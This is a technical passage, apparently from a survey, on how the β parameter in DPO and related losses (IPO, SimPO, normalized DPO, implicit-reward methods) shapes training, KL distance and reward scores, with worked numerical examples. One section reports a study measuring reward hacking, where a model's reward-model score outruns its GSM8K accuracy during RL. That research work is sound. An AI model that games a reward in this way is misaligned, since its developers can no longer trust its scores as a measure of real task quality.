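Wu and colleagues treat β as a control on how cautious the updates are. They suggest that pairs whose responses are similar in quality are informative and benefit from the larger updates at low β, whereas a low β on easier pairs leads to overfitting. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how β weights pairs with different gaps.

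Label noise could also explain it. People often disagree about responses of similar quality. In the constructed pairs, no annotator compared the responses and the dataset's response is always labeled the winner, so a model that learns to recognize Pythia's writing can predict nearly every label. Suppose a typical label has 65 percent agreement in the first dataset and 95 percent in the second. The best-fitting gaps are then as follows.

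| Agreement | Gap at β = 0.1 (nats) | Gap at β = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 5.9 |

The best settings for the two datasets have almost the same gap, 6.2 nats for the first and 5.9 for the second. On these assumed figures, the best distance from the reference might be similar for both datasets, and reaching it requires a larger β when the labels are less noisy. If so, the two datasets' win rates should line up better when plotted against measured KL than against β.

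Besides changing the difference in quality, the replacement brought in rejected responses from the same model family as the models being trained, so DPO lowered the probability of text much like those models' own output. At β = 0.1 this may have made their writing worse in general, which could explain a win rate as low as 7 percent. Training on rejected responses of similarly low quality from an unrelated model would test this.

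### Beta before a second stage of training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, ask whether a cautious DPO run makes later reinforcement learning safer. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, then continued training each model against scores from three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To measure reward hacking, they divided the reward models' score and the accuracy each by its initial value, then added up how far the score exceeded accuracy. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the lowest β to the highest.

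They attribute the increase to a loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. In their proposition, the entropy of the best policy never rises as β increases, but the proof in their appendix gives the opposite result, that the derivative of entropy with respect to β is never negative.

The proof's direction is correct when the reference assigns all responses equal probability, because a larger β then keeps the policy closer to an even spread. For other references, neither direction holds in general. Suppose the reference gives a worse response a probability of 0.9 and a better one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. The best policy's entropy is 0.35 nats at β = 10, 0.69 at β = 0.5 and 0.004 at β = 0.1. Lowering β first makes the policy more even and then concentrates it on the better response.

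Mean entropy per token on a set of GSM8K prompts was nearly the same for all three DPO models, between 0.81 and 0.82. This isn't surprising, since all three values of β are well above the usual 0.1. If labelers agree 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap is only 4.5 nats at the lowest β and 0.6 at the highest.

The three settings are also hard to relate to the preference data. For each pair, Sahoo and colleagues computed the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. They then set β to the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of these differences, each divided by the median, so the middle value is 1 for any dataset. They said they wanted to match β to the size of the preference signal, but dividing by the median removes that size, so doubling every difference would leave all three values of β unchanged.

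The penalty for moving away from the DPO model during reinforcement learning is also proportional to β, so the highest setting had a coefficient 7.7 times as large as the lowest, before an adjustment for how far each policy had moved. The experiment therefore varied both the DPO stage and the reinforcement learning stage. Using one penalty coefficient for all three models would isolate the effect of the DPO stage. Testing more settings would also help, because three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

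### Whether measured KL follows beta

None of these experiments reports the KL divergence from the reference after DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β with each of three losses (DPO, IPO and a hinge loss). After one epoch, the KL divergence clearly depended on β for all three losses.

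This supports using the common reading to order runs that differ only in β. But β alone did not determine how far a model moved from the reference. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally ended with a lower KL than the other losses at the same β. The distance also grew during training, and many of the runs with the weakest constraint performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

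Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe their seven values of β as different "KL budgets". But the same β led to different distances depending on the model, the loss and when the distance was measured, whereas a budget would normally set the same cap for every model. Part of the difference between IPO and DPO probably comes from their formulas, since β sets a fixed target gap in IPO and divides the label log-odds in DPO.

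### Summed and averaged log-ratios

Values of β also can't be carried over between losses that handle response length differently. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens in a response. Some variants divide the sum by the number of tokens, so that the number inside the sigmoid is

β ( ℓ_w/|y_w| − ℓ_l/|y_l| ),

where ℓ is the summed log-ratio of a response and |y| is its length in tokens. If both responses have 300 tokens, this equals (β/300)Δ. An averaged β of 5 therefore has the same effect as a summed β of about 0.017. It looks 50 times as large as the usual 0.1 but is about a sixth of it.

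When the lengths differ, no conversion is exact. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of −20 nats, while the rejected one has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of −15. The summed gap is −5 nats, so the pair is misordered under standard DPO. Per token, the log-ratios are −0.05 and −0.075, so the pair is correctly ordered under the averaged loss, and no positive β in the summed loss can reproduce that ordering.

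Averaging the log-ratio over tokens also changes what β means as a KL weight. At an averaged β of 5, each nat of a response's log-ratio is weighted by 0.05 in a 100-token response and by 0.005 in a 1,000-token one. The KL penalty from which DPO is derived gives every nat the same weight, whatever the response's length. An averaged loss instead gives equal weight to equal changes in the average log-ratio per token.

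SimPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, but its β isn't a KL weight because the loss contains no reference model. The practical size of its target margin, γ, also depends on β, since the gradient for a pair stays above half its maximum until the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β nats per token.

Fan and colleagues varied γ on the two kinds of pairs from *β-DPO*, training Pythia-2.8B with β = 2 on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality and β = 10 on the others. The fourth column below gives γ divided by β.

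| Pairs | β | γ | γ/β (nats per token) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| Similar quality | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9% |
| Similar quality | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| Clearly different | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5% |
| Clearly different | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7% |
| Clearly different | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2% |

They conclude that γ matters much more for pairs of similar quality. But the runs on those pairs covered lead targets (γ/β) from 0.5 to 3 nats per token, while the runs on pairs of clearly different quality covered only 0.1 to 0.6. Most of the variation comes from the single run at 3 nats per token, or 900 nats over a 300-token response. Using the same values of γ/β on both datasets would show whether the data or the target caused the difference.

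### A sweep that separates the roles

A better sweep treats β, the learning rate and the length of training as separate settings. For example, a developer could train with β = 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 at three learning rates each, for 12 runs. Every run would use the same loss, data order, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. With Adam, the same three learning rates are a reasonable starting point for every β. With SGD, the learning rates should be higher at smaller β.

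If the best β or the best learning rate is at the edge of its range, the range needs to be wider. Chai tested β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 at one learning rate and, judging by responses to 50 prompts, found 0.2 best, so the optimum could be higher. In the *β-DPO* experiment, the best β was the smallest value tested for one dataset and the largest for the other. Developers should also choose the learning rate on different prompts from those they use to compare values of β. Otherwise a β can look better just because one of its three runs was lucky.

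The developer would record the gap for every held-out pair, the KL per token and per response, and a measure of quality such as the win rate at several points in each run. The developer would also need to measure the untrained model's quality in the same way, to tell whether a run with a poor score lost ability or never gained it. Repeating the main settings with a few seeds would show how much results vary by chance.

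The next step is to compare runs at the same KL. Suppose the run at β = 0.1 finishes 20 nats per response from the reference with a win rate of 60 percent, and the run at β = 0.3 finishes at 8 nats with 55 percent. If the β = 0.1 run also had a 55 percent win rate at 8 nats, β made no difference at that distance, and the β = 0.1 run finished with a higher win rate only because it moved further from the reference. If its win rate at 8 nats was 50 percent, the larger β produced a better policy at the same distance, perhaps because it weighted the pairs differently.

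Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues already plot their results in a similar way, with win rate against the square root of KL, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Across their runs, win rates first rise with this distance and then fall. A simple function of the distance fits the win rates well, which suggests that much of β's effect on quality in their experiment came from changing how far the policy moved.

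A checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run, because the learning rate usually falls toward zero by the end of a run. If a comparison depends on an early checkpoint, the developer should confirm it with a separate short run that has its own schedule. Runs at some values of β may also never reach the chosen KL, in which case they can be compared only at KL values that both runs reach.

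Even this design can't separate the KL weight from the noise in the labels, because β is their ratio. But a developer can add a known amount of noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random tenth of the pairs. For a pair with 80 percent agreement, this would lower the agreement to 74 percent and the log-odds from 1.386 to 1.046. To keep the same gap, β has to fall by about a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.075. If the best β falls by roughly that much, label noise becomes a more likely explanation for the different optima in the *β-DPO* experiment.

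## Using implicit rewards outside the training run

A DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model that scores each response by its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses, label new preference pairs, filter datasets or supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

Once training is over, β is just a multiplier on the log-ratio, and some uses of the score don't depend on it.

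| Use of the score | Effect of doubling β in the score |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt, or picking the best of n | None |
| Accuracy on labeled pairs | None |
| Keeping the fifth of pairs with the largest margins | None |
| Predicting preference probabilities | Probabilities move away from 50 percent |
| Keeping pairs whose margin exceeds a fixed threshold | More pairs pass |
| Adding another reward or a length penalty | The added term counts half as much |
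| Averaging with models trained at other values of β | The other models count half as much |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed KL weight | The best policy's log-ratio gaps double |

### Benchmarks that need only the order

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A model is correct if it scores the better response higher, so guessing is correct half the time. For DPO models, the benchmark compares the log-ratios of the two responses without multiplying them by β. Leaving out β does not change which response scores higher. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored 76.1 and Zephyr-7B-beta scored 71.8, while the best separately trained reward model scored 89.0.

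The choice of reference model has a large effect on the accuracy of implicit rewards. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model and compared the policy's log-probabilities alone, average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points, depending on the model. Using a similar but wrong reference reduced accuracy to about chance. They note that some developers release DPO models without clearly documenting the reference, which makes those models hard to reuse as reward models.

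*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, also leaves out β. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model averaged 55.4 on the benchmark, compared with 70.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reward model of the same size.

Ordinary reward models have no common scale either. According to *VerifyBench* (2025), their scales vary so much between implementations that benchmarks compare pairs of responses instead of raw scores. For questions with several correct answers, though, *RewardBench 2* (2025) checks whether the score margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Doubling β doubles both the margin and the spread of implicit rewards, so the result stays the same.

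A developer therefore can't determine the scale of a model's scores from a benchmark result. Two reward models with the same accuracy can require very different KL weights in reinforcement learning.

### Probabilities and thresholds

Suppose a DPO model has log-ratio gaps of 4 nats on one preference pair and 12 nats on another. A developer multiplies each gap by beta to get a reward margin and keeps only the pairs with a margin of at least 1.

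| β in the score | Margins | Predicted preference probabilities | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.60 and 0.77 | One |
| 0.5 | 2 and 6 | 0.88 and 0.998 | Both |

Both rows use the same policy and responses. A rule that kept the half of pairs with the larger margins would select the 12-nat pair at either β.

The same applies when developers use implicit rewards to choose pairs for training or annotation. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2024 papers that select pairs this way to make annotation more efficient. A developer looking for uncertain pairs would pick those with margins near zero, and one looking for mislabeled pairs would inspect those with large negative margins. In either case, β doesn't affect which pairs are selected if the developer takes a fixed share of them.

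A cutoff on the reward margin has to change in proportion to β to keep selecting the same pairs. A cutoff stated as a probability also has to change with β, because a predicted preference of 73 percent is equivalent to a margin of 1.

### Rescaling scores and retraining the model

The filter example changes β only in the score. Retraining the model at β = 0.5 would also change the gaps. If 4 and 12 nats were the best fit at β = 0.1 and the policy were fully flexible, retraining at 0.5 would give gaps of 0.8 and 2.4 nats, so the margins would still be 0.4 and 1.2 and the filter would still keep one pair. Training runs often stop far from the best fit, so the margins after retraining are hard to predict.

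Retraining can also change how the model ranks responses, which multiplying finished scores by a positive number never does. For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter t, and its log-ratios for responses A, B and C are t, t² and 0, up to a shared constant. Labelers compare only A and C and prefer A 73 percent of the time, so training makes βt equal to 1.

| Training β | t | Log-ratios of A, B and C (nats) | Best of three |
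|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.01 and 0 | A |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10, 100 and 0 | B |

Both models fit the labels perfectly, but they disagree about B, which no labeler compared with anything. They disagree because B's log-ratio isn't proportional to t, so changing β changes the set of rewards that the policy can represent. The same is generally true of neural networks. A developer who wants a good reward model has to train at several values of β and compare the models' accuracy on held-out pairs, because changing β in a single model's scores can't improve its accuracy.

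### Scores for different prompts

Even with the same β, implicit rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, because they leave out the term β log Z(x), which varies with the prompt.

Suppose one prompt has two responses with rewards 5 and 4, another has two with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half. At β = 1, the best policy gives the better response 73 percent of the probability on both prompts, so the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 on both. The responses with rewards 5 and 1 get the same score because the implicit reward omits a constant for each prompt, 4.62 for the first and 0.62 for the second.

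The implicit reward also depends on how well the reference already answers the prompt. With rewards of 1 and 0 again and β = 1, the better response has an implicit reward of 0.98 if the reference gives it a probability of 1 percent. If the reference gives it 99 percent, its implicit reward is only 0.006, because training can hardly make it more likely.

A filter that keeps responses with an implicit reward above some threshold would throw out good answers that the reference model was already likely to give. Averaging implicit rewards over many prompts also doesn't show which prompts a model answers well. Margins are safer because each is the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt-dependent constant cancels.

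Sampling more responses can't recover the prompt-dependent constant. The average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the reference is 1 for every prompt, so the two models' probabilities contain no information about how good the responses to a prompt are overall. An ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs has a similar problem in principle, since the labels never compare responses to different prompts.

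### Length penalties and other added terms

DICE, a method from Chen, Liu and colleagues, uses implicit rewards to produce new training data for the same model. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, with the policy from before the round as the new reference. Llama-3-8B-DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2 to 27.6 percent after two rounds, then fell to 20.6 percent after a third.

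If DICE ranked responses by implicit reward alone, β in the score would have no effect. But the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, so Chen, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty:

score = β × log-ratio − α × length in characters.

The ranking now depends on the ratio α/β. For Zephyr, α was 0.023, so α/β is 0.23 nats per character if β is 0.1 and 2.3 nats per character if β is 0.01.

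"Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards" subtracts a length penalty, weighted by α, from the implicit reward. It doesn't normalize the implicit reward, but it searches for the α at which winning and losing responses have nearly the same average length. Doubling the β in the reward would therefore double the α that the search finds and produce the same pairs. The paper does tune the β used in training, choosing between 0.01 and 0.1 by performance on AlpacaEval 2.

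Reusing α = 0.023 with a different β would not be safe. Halving β in the score while keeping α fixed gives the same ranking as doubling α, and Chen, Liu and colleagues tested a doubled α. These are their results for Zephyr when it was trained only on generated pairs.

| α | Average response length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% |
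| 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% |

A factor of two in the scale of the implicit reward would therefore have removed most of the benefit of the penalty.

The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o about which response was better in 69.8 percent of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The comparison probably favors the implicit reward, because the pairs came from the dataset that DICE built by taking the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards out of 16. Pairs with similar implicit rewards were therefore unlikely to be included.

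Scale also matters when averaging the scores of several DPO models. Suppose a model trained at β = 0.1 has a log-ratio gap of 12 nats in favor of response A, and a model trained at β = 0.5 has a gap of 4 nats in favor of response B. The average gap favors A by 4 nats. Multiplying each gap by its model's β gives reward margins of 1.2 for A and 2 for B, so the average margin favors B by 0.4.

If both models fit the same labels well, averaging the margins is the better choice, because the best-fitting margins are the same at every β. If one model's training stopped early, its margins are too small and it gets too little weight in the average. Comparing each model's predicted preferences with held-out labels would show this.

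### Rewards for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which usually requires labels for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost. They train an implicit reward on whole solutions and then score a step by β times the log-ratio of its tokens. Adding up the scores of all steps so far gives a value for the partial solution, which they prove equals

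β log E[ exp(r/β) ],

where r is the implicit reward of the finished solution and the average runs over ways in which the reference might continue. For a fixed r, this value approaches the average reward of the continuations as β grows and the highest reward among them as β shrinks.

β can therefore change which partial solution looks better. Suppose one partial solution always leads to a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability.

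| β | Value of the certain solution | Value of the uncertain solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.97 |

The table assumes that retraining at each β gives the finished solutions the same rewards. Multiplying a trained model's scores by a positive constant would not change the order of the partial solutions, because all their values would be scaled equally.

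Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05, a value they say they determined empirically, and don't normalize the scores. Most of their tests pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to math problems, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the scale of the finished scores doesn't affect the results. The version trained with DPO averaged 50.4 percent correct, versus 47.8 percent for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations.

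As a policy, the same model solved 25.8 percent of the problems, down from 45.2 percent before training. The best β for a reward model may therefore be a poor choice for a model that writes the answers itself.

Yuan and colleagues also combine their scores with majority voting, by adding the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Doubling every score doesn't change the winning answer, but adding the same constant to every score can. Suppose three solutions with scores of −0.1 reach one answer and a single solution with a score of −0.2 reaches another. The totals are −0.3 and −0.2, so the second answer wins. Adding 1 to every score makes the totals 2.7 and 0.8, so the first answer wins. Voting with whole-response implicit rewards would therefore depend on the missing prompt constant, even though all the solutions answer the same prompt.

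One variant trains on single solutions labeled right or wrong, and treats the sigmoid of the implicit reward as the probability that a solution is right. Such labels could determine the additive constant in an ordinary reward model, but a log-ratio is more constrained. If 45 percent of the reference's solutions to a problem are right, no policy can raise their total probability by more than a factor of 2.2. Their average log-ratio is then at most 0.8 nats, which at β = 0.05 gives an implicit reward of 0.04 and a predicted probability of 51 percent. The scores may still rank solutions well, but they can't be accurate probabilities of being right.

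*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also objects that training fits only the implicit reward summed over a whole response, while the method later scores partial responses. The formula for partial solutions is exact for any two language models, but it averages over continuations that the training data may never have covered, so a step's score is only as accurate as the implicit reward on those continuations.

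### Reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

For a given reference model, the best policy depends on the reward r and the KL weight λ only through r/λ, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. The size of an implicit reward therefore matters for reinforcement learning only relative to the KL weight.

For the pair with a gap of 4 nats, the table shows what the target gap would be if reinforcement learning started from the original reference.

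| β in the score | Margin | Gap at KL weight 0.1 (nats) | Gap at KL weight 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

If reinforcement learning on the implicit reward uses the same reference model and a KL weight equal to β, the best policy is the DPO model itself, even on new prompts. For the best policy to differ, the developer has to change the KL weight or the reference, add another reward, or update the implicit reward during training.

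Chen, Liu and colleagues trained Zephyr on its own implicit reward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7 to 13.3 percent, and its ordinary win rate fell from 10.7 to 8.6 percent. One round of DICE reached 19.0 percent on the length-controlled measure and 17.7 percent on the ordinary one. The researchers used the PPO library's recommended settings and say that more tuning might help.

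The KL weight, λ, would be a good setting to tune first. If the penalty measures distance from the DPO model, the best policy's gaps from the original reference are 1 + β/λ times those of the DPO model. At β = 0.1, this factor is 1.1 for λ = 1 and 11 for λ = 0.01. The experiment doesn't distinguish a weakness of PPO from a mismatch between the reward scale and the KL weight.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) presents PRIME, a method that uses step rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy receives a reward for a correct final answer and implicit rewards for its steps, and the implicit reward model keeps learning from the correctness of new answers. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved average performance on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1 percent over the supervised model. Because that figure is for the whole method, it doesn't show how much the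 result depends on β.

β matters here because it sets the exchange rate between the two rewards. If the final answer earns 1 or 0, a log-ratio of 10 nats over the steps adds 0.5 at β = 0.05 but 5 at β = 0.5. In the second case, the step rewards could easily outweigh a correct answer.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. This removes a constant that all responses to a prompt share, but leaves the scale set by β. Dividing the combined reward by its standard deviation would remove the overall scale, but the balance between step rewards and answer rewards would still depend on β.

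*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act over many steps, and its reference also changes during training. The step reward is β times the log-ratio between the reward model and a recent version of the policy. If the policy becomes more similar to the reward model, the log-ratios shrink toward zero, and the step rewards become smaller relative to the reward for completing the task, even though β stays the same.

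## Losses that separate beta from the step size

A developer who wants to vary β without changing the step size can rescale the learning rate by hand. Several researchers have changed the loss instead. Kruzhilov divides out the prefactor β, while others use a fixed target or give the policy and the reference separate coefficients. Another method adjusts the KL weight only after training, during text generation.

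### Dividing the loss by beta

Kruzhilov starts by dividing the DPO loss by β, which gives

(1/β) log(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The derivative with respect to Δ is now −σ(−βΔ), without the prefactor β. It starts at −1/2 for every β and rises toward zero as the gap grows, and β still determines how quickly it rises.

At Δ = 0 the divided loss equals (log 2)/β, which is 6.9 at β = 0.1 and 693 at β = 0.001. Kruzhilov subtracts this constant so that every run starts at zero. The normalized loss is

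L_norm = (1/β) log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 ),

a function called the centered softplus, which he takes from earlier work on neural networks.

Dividing a loss by a positive number and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy minimizes it, so the normalized loss has the same minimizer as the DPO loss for every β above zero. The best-fitting margin is still the log-odds of the label, and β is still the ratio λ/s.

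As β approaches zero, the normalized loss approaches −Δ/2. Kruzhilov uses this linear function as the loss at β = 0, where the ordinary DPO loss has no gradient. The linear loss has a constant gradient of −1/2, so a pair keeps its full weight however wide its gap becomes, and no finite gap minimizes the loss. The reference model adds only a constant, so it does not affect training. The linear loss is essentially the unweighted baseline that produced repetitive summaries in the original DPO experiments.

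As β grows without bound, the normalized loss approaches max(−Δ, 0). Pairs with a positive gap then have no gradient, and misordered pairs all have a gradient of −1.

### Where training stops under the normalized loss

Kruzhilov applies his stopping model to the new gradient. If a pair stops moving once σ(−βΔ) falls to a tolerance τ below one half, its final gap is

Δ* = (1/β) log( (1 − τ)/τ ).

The logarithm doesn't contain β, so Δ* is proportional to 1/β and has no dead zone or peak. With τ = 0.01, the gap is 9.2 nats at β = 0.5, 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 460 nats at β = 0.01.

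A run can end long before its gaps reach 460 nats, however. With a constant gradient length g and learning rates that sum to H, integrating the SGD step for the normalized loss gives

Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = g²H.

For small β, the left-hand side is about 2Δ, so the gap Δ levels off at g²H/2. The table uses the gradient length and schedule from the HelpSteer3 sweep, with the normalized learning rate chosen to match ordinary DPO at β = 0.01.

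| β | Final gap, DPO loss (nats) | Final gap, normalized loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 284 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 264 |
| 0.01 | 162 | 162 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 11 |

These values are calculated, and the same equation overestimated the measured gaps at larger β. They still show the difference in shape, since the gap under the normalized loss falls steadily as β rises, but more slowly than 1/β.

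### Tests of the normalized loss

The normalized gradient is the DPO gradient divided by β, so multiplying the learning rate η by β makes each SGD step identical to a step of ordinary DPO. Kruzhilov checked this by repeating the UltraFeedback runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 with the normalized loss. Both original runs had ηβ = 10⁻⁵, so a normalized learning rate of 10⁻⁵ matches each of them.

| β | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval, prompts followed |
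|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | DPO | 48.6% | 78.2% |
| 0.01 | Normalized | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | DPO | 62.4% | 79.8% |
| 0.02 | Normalized | 63.4% | 79.7% |

Changing the loss made much less difference than changing β. On HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov compared the two losses at β = 0.01 over eight pairs of runs with matching seeds. The average length-controlled win rate was 54.7 percent with the DPO loss and 55.5 percent with the normalized loss, and the IFEval scores were 80.1 and 81.2 percent. He found no statistically significant difference on any metric. He notes that eight pairs can't exclude a small systematic effect, but the algebra makes one unlikely. Apart from rounding and other numerical noise, the paired runs take the same steps, so the experiment is mainly a check on the code.

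He therefore doesn't claim that the normalized loss trains better models. Sweeping β at a fixed normalized learning rate is the same as sweeping β in ordinary DPO with the learning rate proportional to 1/β, which doesn't require changing the loss. Only β = 0 has no counterpart in ordinary DPO. These SGD comparisons use only β = 0.01 and 0.02, so they don't test the predicted 1/β rule over a wide range.

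Normalizing the loss helps even less with Adam, because Adam already cancels the prefactor at common values of β. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs with Adam and the normalized loss, the run at β = 0 was less stable than any run with a positive β. He attributes this to the loss at β = 0 being linear, with no lower bound.

The gradient clipping threshold needs rechecking when a developer switches between DPO and a loss normalized by β. In the HelpSteer3 run at β = 0.0025, dividing by β would raise the length of the early gradient from 0.33 to about 130. Clipping at 1 would leave the early DPO gradients unchanged but shorten the normalized ones by a factor of more than 100.

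### How comparable the normalized losses are

The normalized loss separates runs that look identical under the DPO loss. Gaps of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and 50 nats at β = 0.02 give the same DPO loss but normalized losses of −38 and −19. In a three-epoch UltraFeedback comparison, Kruzhilov's final normalized training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, while the DPO losses were nearly equal.

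His conclusion that normalized losses are comparable across β is only partly true, because the same policy still gets different values at different β. A gap of 100 nats has a normalized loss of −38 at β = 0.01 and −28 at β = 0.02. The lowest possible value, −(log 2)/β, also rises with β, from −69 at β = 0.01 to −6.9 at β = 0.1. For any nonzero gap, the normalized loss is lower at smaller β, so a run with a small β has an advantage even if it has learned no more than the others. To rank finished policies, developers still need to evaluate them at the same β.

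### IPO's target gap

IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed to keep gaps finite under unanimous labels, penalizes the squared distance from a target gap:

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward: the probability that a response beats another response drawn from the reference policy. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the best policy's gap under this objective is the difference between two such win probabilities, divided by the KL weight.

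Suppose the reference produces only two responses, each half the time, and 80 percent of labelers prefer the first. Against a random draw from the reference, the first response wins 65 percent of the time and the second 35 percent, counting a draw of the same response as half a win. At β = 0.1, the optimal gap between their log probabilities is the difference in win rates divided by β, which is 0.3/0.1, or 3 nats. Fitting the squared loss to the labels gives the same gap, because the 20 percent of votes for the second response lower it from the 5-nat target. DPO's loss on these labels is lowest at a gap of 13.9 nats.

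β has a more definite meaning here than in DPO. Win probabilities have a natural unit, so IPO's β is the win probability that the policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence. The noise scale affects the win probabilities but is no longer hidden inside β.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target margin, βΔ = 1/2, for every pair. This strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true reward difference is small and weakens it for pairs whose true difference is large. The criticism applies most directly to datasets with one label per pair. When a pair has several labels, or labels are pooled across similar pairs, disagreement among the labels lowers the fitted margin, as in the 80 percent example.

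The target must also be large enough to reverse the reference model's ranking when that ranking is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that IPO fits the policy's log-probability difference to the reference's difference plus a constant. If the reference favors the rejected response by 20 nats, a policy that hits the target ranks the pair correctly only when that constant, 1/(2β), exceeds 20, so β must be below 0.025.

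In IPO, lowering β enlarges the first steps, the opposite of its effect in DPO. The gradient of the IPO loss with respect to Δ is 2(Δ − 1/(2β)), which equals −1/β at the start. But *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey, writes the loss as (βΔ − 1/2)², which is the usual IPO loss multiplied by β². This version has the same minimizer, but its initial gradient is −β.

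| Loss | Initial gradient size, β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Normalized DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IPO, (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| IPO, (βΔ − 1/2)² | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.01, the usual form of IPO has an initial gradient 20,000 times as large as DPO's, so an SGD learning rate tuned for DPO would probably be far too high for IPO. Multiplying the usual form by β instead of β² would make the initial gradient −1 at every β, which is the same kind of normalization as Kruzhilov's. Adam removes most of the difference between these versions.

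If g stays constant, though, SGD on the usual form of IPO moves the gap the same fraction of the way to its target in a given number of steps, whatever the value of β. The gap is therefore proportional to 1/β throughout training, not just at the end.

For log-linear policies, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) reduces IPO to a linear regression whose solution is proportional to 1/β. As with DPO's logistic regression, a developer could solve it once and rescale the result for any β. This rescaling doesn't work for a neural network.

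### Separate coefficients for the policy and the reference

In DPO, the same β multiplies the policy's log-probabilities and the reference's. Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, gives them separate coefficients. If D is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and D_ref is the same difference under the reference, Cho's loss is

−log σ(βD − γD_ref).

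Setting γ = β gives ordinary DPO. Cho separates them because two reference models can rank all responses in the same order but have log-probability differences of different sizes. If one reference's differences are twice as large as the other's, halving γ compensates exactly. Changing β alone can't do this, because it also rescales the policy's term.

γ also changes which pairs dominate early training. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, D equals D_ref, and the sigmoid weight of a pair is σ((γ − β)D_ref). The table gives this weight at β = 0.1 for two pairs.

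| γ | Reference favors the chosen response by 10 nats | Reference favors the rejected response by 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Training begins by correcting the reference model's ranking mistakes when γ is below β, but by widening the gaps on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly when γ is above β.

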